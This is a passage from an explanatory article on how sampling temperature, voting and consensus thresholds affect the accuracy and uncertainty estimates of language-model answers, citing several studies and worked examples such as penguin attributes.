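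So the number of replies doesn't explain the whole gain, at least for this model and this test. The choice of baseline also seems to matter. The same model gained 13.3 points on the same problems when the baseline was T = 0.6, so moving to T = 0.7 may account for about half of that gain. The largest gain in the study, 18 points, came from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the questions about characters' beliefs. Those questions are multiple-choice, so guesses often succeed, and the researchers checked reasoning only on the competition problems.

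A follow-up study found that a well-chosen single temperature gives most of the benefit of combining several. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 replies per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three of the same kinds of test. They then calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of replies between temperatures. This division beat each fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of replies. The advantage was much smaller when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of replies.

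They explain that dividing the replies among temperatures leaves fewer at each question's best temperature. Suppose each of two questions has a 3 per cent chance of a correct reply at its own best temperature, no chance at the other's, and a 2 per cent chance at a compromise temperature. With 100 replies per question, using the compromise throughout solves each question 87 per cent of the time, while taking 50 replies at each of the two best temperatures solves it 78 per cent of the time. Dividing the replies works better only if the chance at the compromise is less than about half the chance at the best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperature ranges for different questions usually overlap, even when the questions are hard.

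An even spread of temperatures was still a reasonable fallback in their tests. It did worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but never by much, because some replies were always sampled in a useful range. This would help a researcher with no reference table to tune against. However, they also counted any correct reply as a success, so their study doesn't show how an even spread would affect a majority vote.

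In the earlier example of listing one penguin attribute at a time, spreading draws across temperatures without a checker finds the true attribute less often and the false one more often. Ten draws at T = 1 have a 0.80 chance of mentioning "lays eggs" at least once and a 0.40 chance of mentioning the false attribute "flies" at least once. With five draws at T = 0.5 and five at T = 2, the chances are 0.77 and 0.49.

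### Voting without a checker

Without a checker, the researcher must rely on how often each answer appears. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied votes among repeated replies from one model to arithmetic problems and questions about heart patients' records. They report that changing the temperature affects the accuracy and variety of single replies but "rarely has an effect on the final answer of the ensemble". They give no figures for this, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

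Their explanation divides errors into "deceptiveness", how strongly a question draws the model towards one particular wrong answer, and "bewilderment", how much it scatters replies over other wrong answers. They say temperature changes only bewilderment. This can't be exactly right for a yes/no cell, which has only one wrong answer and so no room for scatter, because temperature still changes how often the model gives that answer. But for one-token replies, temperature never moves the chance of a wrong answer past one half, so the conclusion about the vote still holds.

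The results in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) seem to conflict with this. With one reply, T = 0 did slightly better than higher temperatures, but with a vote over three or five replies, results improved as the temperature rose to 1. This is probably because replies at T = 0 are nearly identical, so voting on them achieves little. The result supports sampling at a nonzero temperature before a vote, but it does not support mixing temperatures.

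When a model reasons before answering, the majority answer can depend on the temperature. In the earlier two-path example, it is "yes" at T = 0.25 but "no" from T = 0.5 upwards. Pooling equal numbers of draws from T = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 gives "no", while a pool drawn mostly at very low temperatures would give "yes". A researcher who pools answers in such a case still has to choose how much weight each temperature gets.

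The vote also doesn't have to settle every cell. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues set a minimum number of matching replies and recorded "no consensus" when no answer reached it. They asked Llama 3 8B to extract three heart measurements from 500 clinical reports at T = 1. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable:

| Measurement | Correct among answers given, loosest threshold | Strictest threshold |
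|---|---|---|
| Pumping strength of the left ventricle | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 93% |

However, this leaves more questions unanswered. When extracting a hierarchy, the researcher could look up the undecided cells in a reference work. Recording them all as blank would defeat the purpose, because a single false blank can remove a category.

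A similar threshold can reduce the number of replies needed. To avoid generating thousands of replies to easy problems, Wu and colleagues stopped once at least 80 per cent of the replies at each temperature agreed and every temperature had the same leading answer. They also left out T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which saves about 25 per cent by itself. Together, the two steps reduced computation by 27 to 46 per cent on average, depending on the model, usually with little loss. The exception was again Qwen3-1.7B on the questions about beliefs, where the share of solved problems fell from 55 to 42 per cent. In an extraction, stopping at early agreement would be enough to record the model's usual answer, whether or not it is correct.

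Combining different models can have the same problem. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models deciding which papers to include in a review often agreed with one another but were not very accurate, so combining their decisions offered little benefit.

### The temperature that best reveals doubt

A researcher may care more about which cells the model is unsure of than about its final answers. The best temperature for finding those cells seems to be close to 1. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked models 3,000 questions about pictures at temperatures from 0.25 to 2, and used the variation in the replies to predict which answers were wrong. Most of the methods they compared worked best around T = 1. They generated the answers being checked at a very low temperature, since the temperature used to measure uncertainty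 need not be the one used to produce the final answer.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports the best results between T = 0.8 and T = 1, and little improvement beyond about 15 replies per question. Lower temperatures made the replies too similar to reveal much uncertainty.

The evidence from text questions is less clear. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested whether a pattern in a model's uncertainty during reasoning could separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 23 points at T = 0.3, 17 at T = 0.5, 22 at T = 0.7 and 14 at T = 1. With only 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so these results don't identify a best temperature, though they count against assuming that T = 1 is always best.

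Even if T = 1 ranks the cells well, its yes-rates may not match how often the model is right. For example, a model might be correct on only 80 per cent of the cells where its yes-rate is 95 per cent. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that adjusting the temperature made Llama's probabilities match its accuracy better, with either 5 or 25 replies per question. For one-token answers, the researcher can make such an adjustment without querying the model again. They can calculate the margins from the yes-rates at T = 1, divide them by a temperature fitted on cells with known answers, and convert the results back to probabilities.

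In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish uncertainty, which is how widely the answers to a question vary, from confidence in a particular answer. They found that confidence better predicted whether an answer was correct. A graded table should therefore record the yes-rate, because an agreement score would be the same for a cell with 90 per cent "yes" answers as for one with 10 per cent.

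### Choosing a procedure

Greedy decoding on one-token yes/no questions gives the model's default answers. If the service allows only T = 1, a researcher can take three draws per cell and ask again only where the draws disagree. If the model reasons before answering, its greedy answer may not be its most common one, so it is better to fix a temperature in advance, take a majority over an odd number of draws, and report the temperature with the table.

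To map the model's graded beliefs, it is best to use its token probabilities if they are available. The alternative is to draw repeatedly at T = 1 and keep every yes-rate. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, 15 draws were enough to rank doubtful answers, but they would be too few to estimate how often a category appears. A yes-rate near one half has a standard error of 13 percentage points with 15 draws, compared with 5 points with 100. The extra draws are most useful for cells that are still in doubt after the first few.

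Sampling lists at T = 1 or higher and keeping even items mentioned only a few times gives the widest set of candidate attributes or subcategories. If a single temperature can't be tuned, an even spread of temperatures is reasonable here, because a later step can remove false candidates. That step can be a separate yes/no question about each candidate at T = 0, much as Funk and colleagues checked their subcategories. Because the same model checks the candidates, this step removes "flies" from the penguin's list only if the model's greedy answer to "Does a penguin fly?" is "no". Catching candidates that the model wrongly confirms requires a reference work or a second model.
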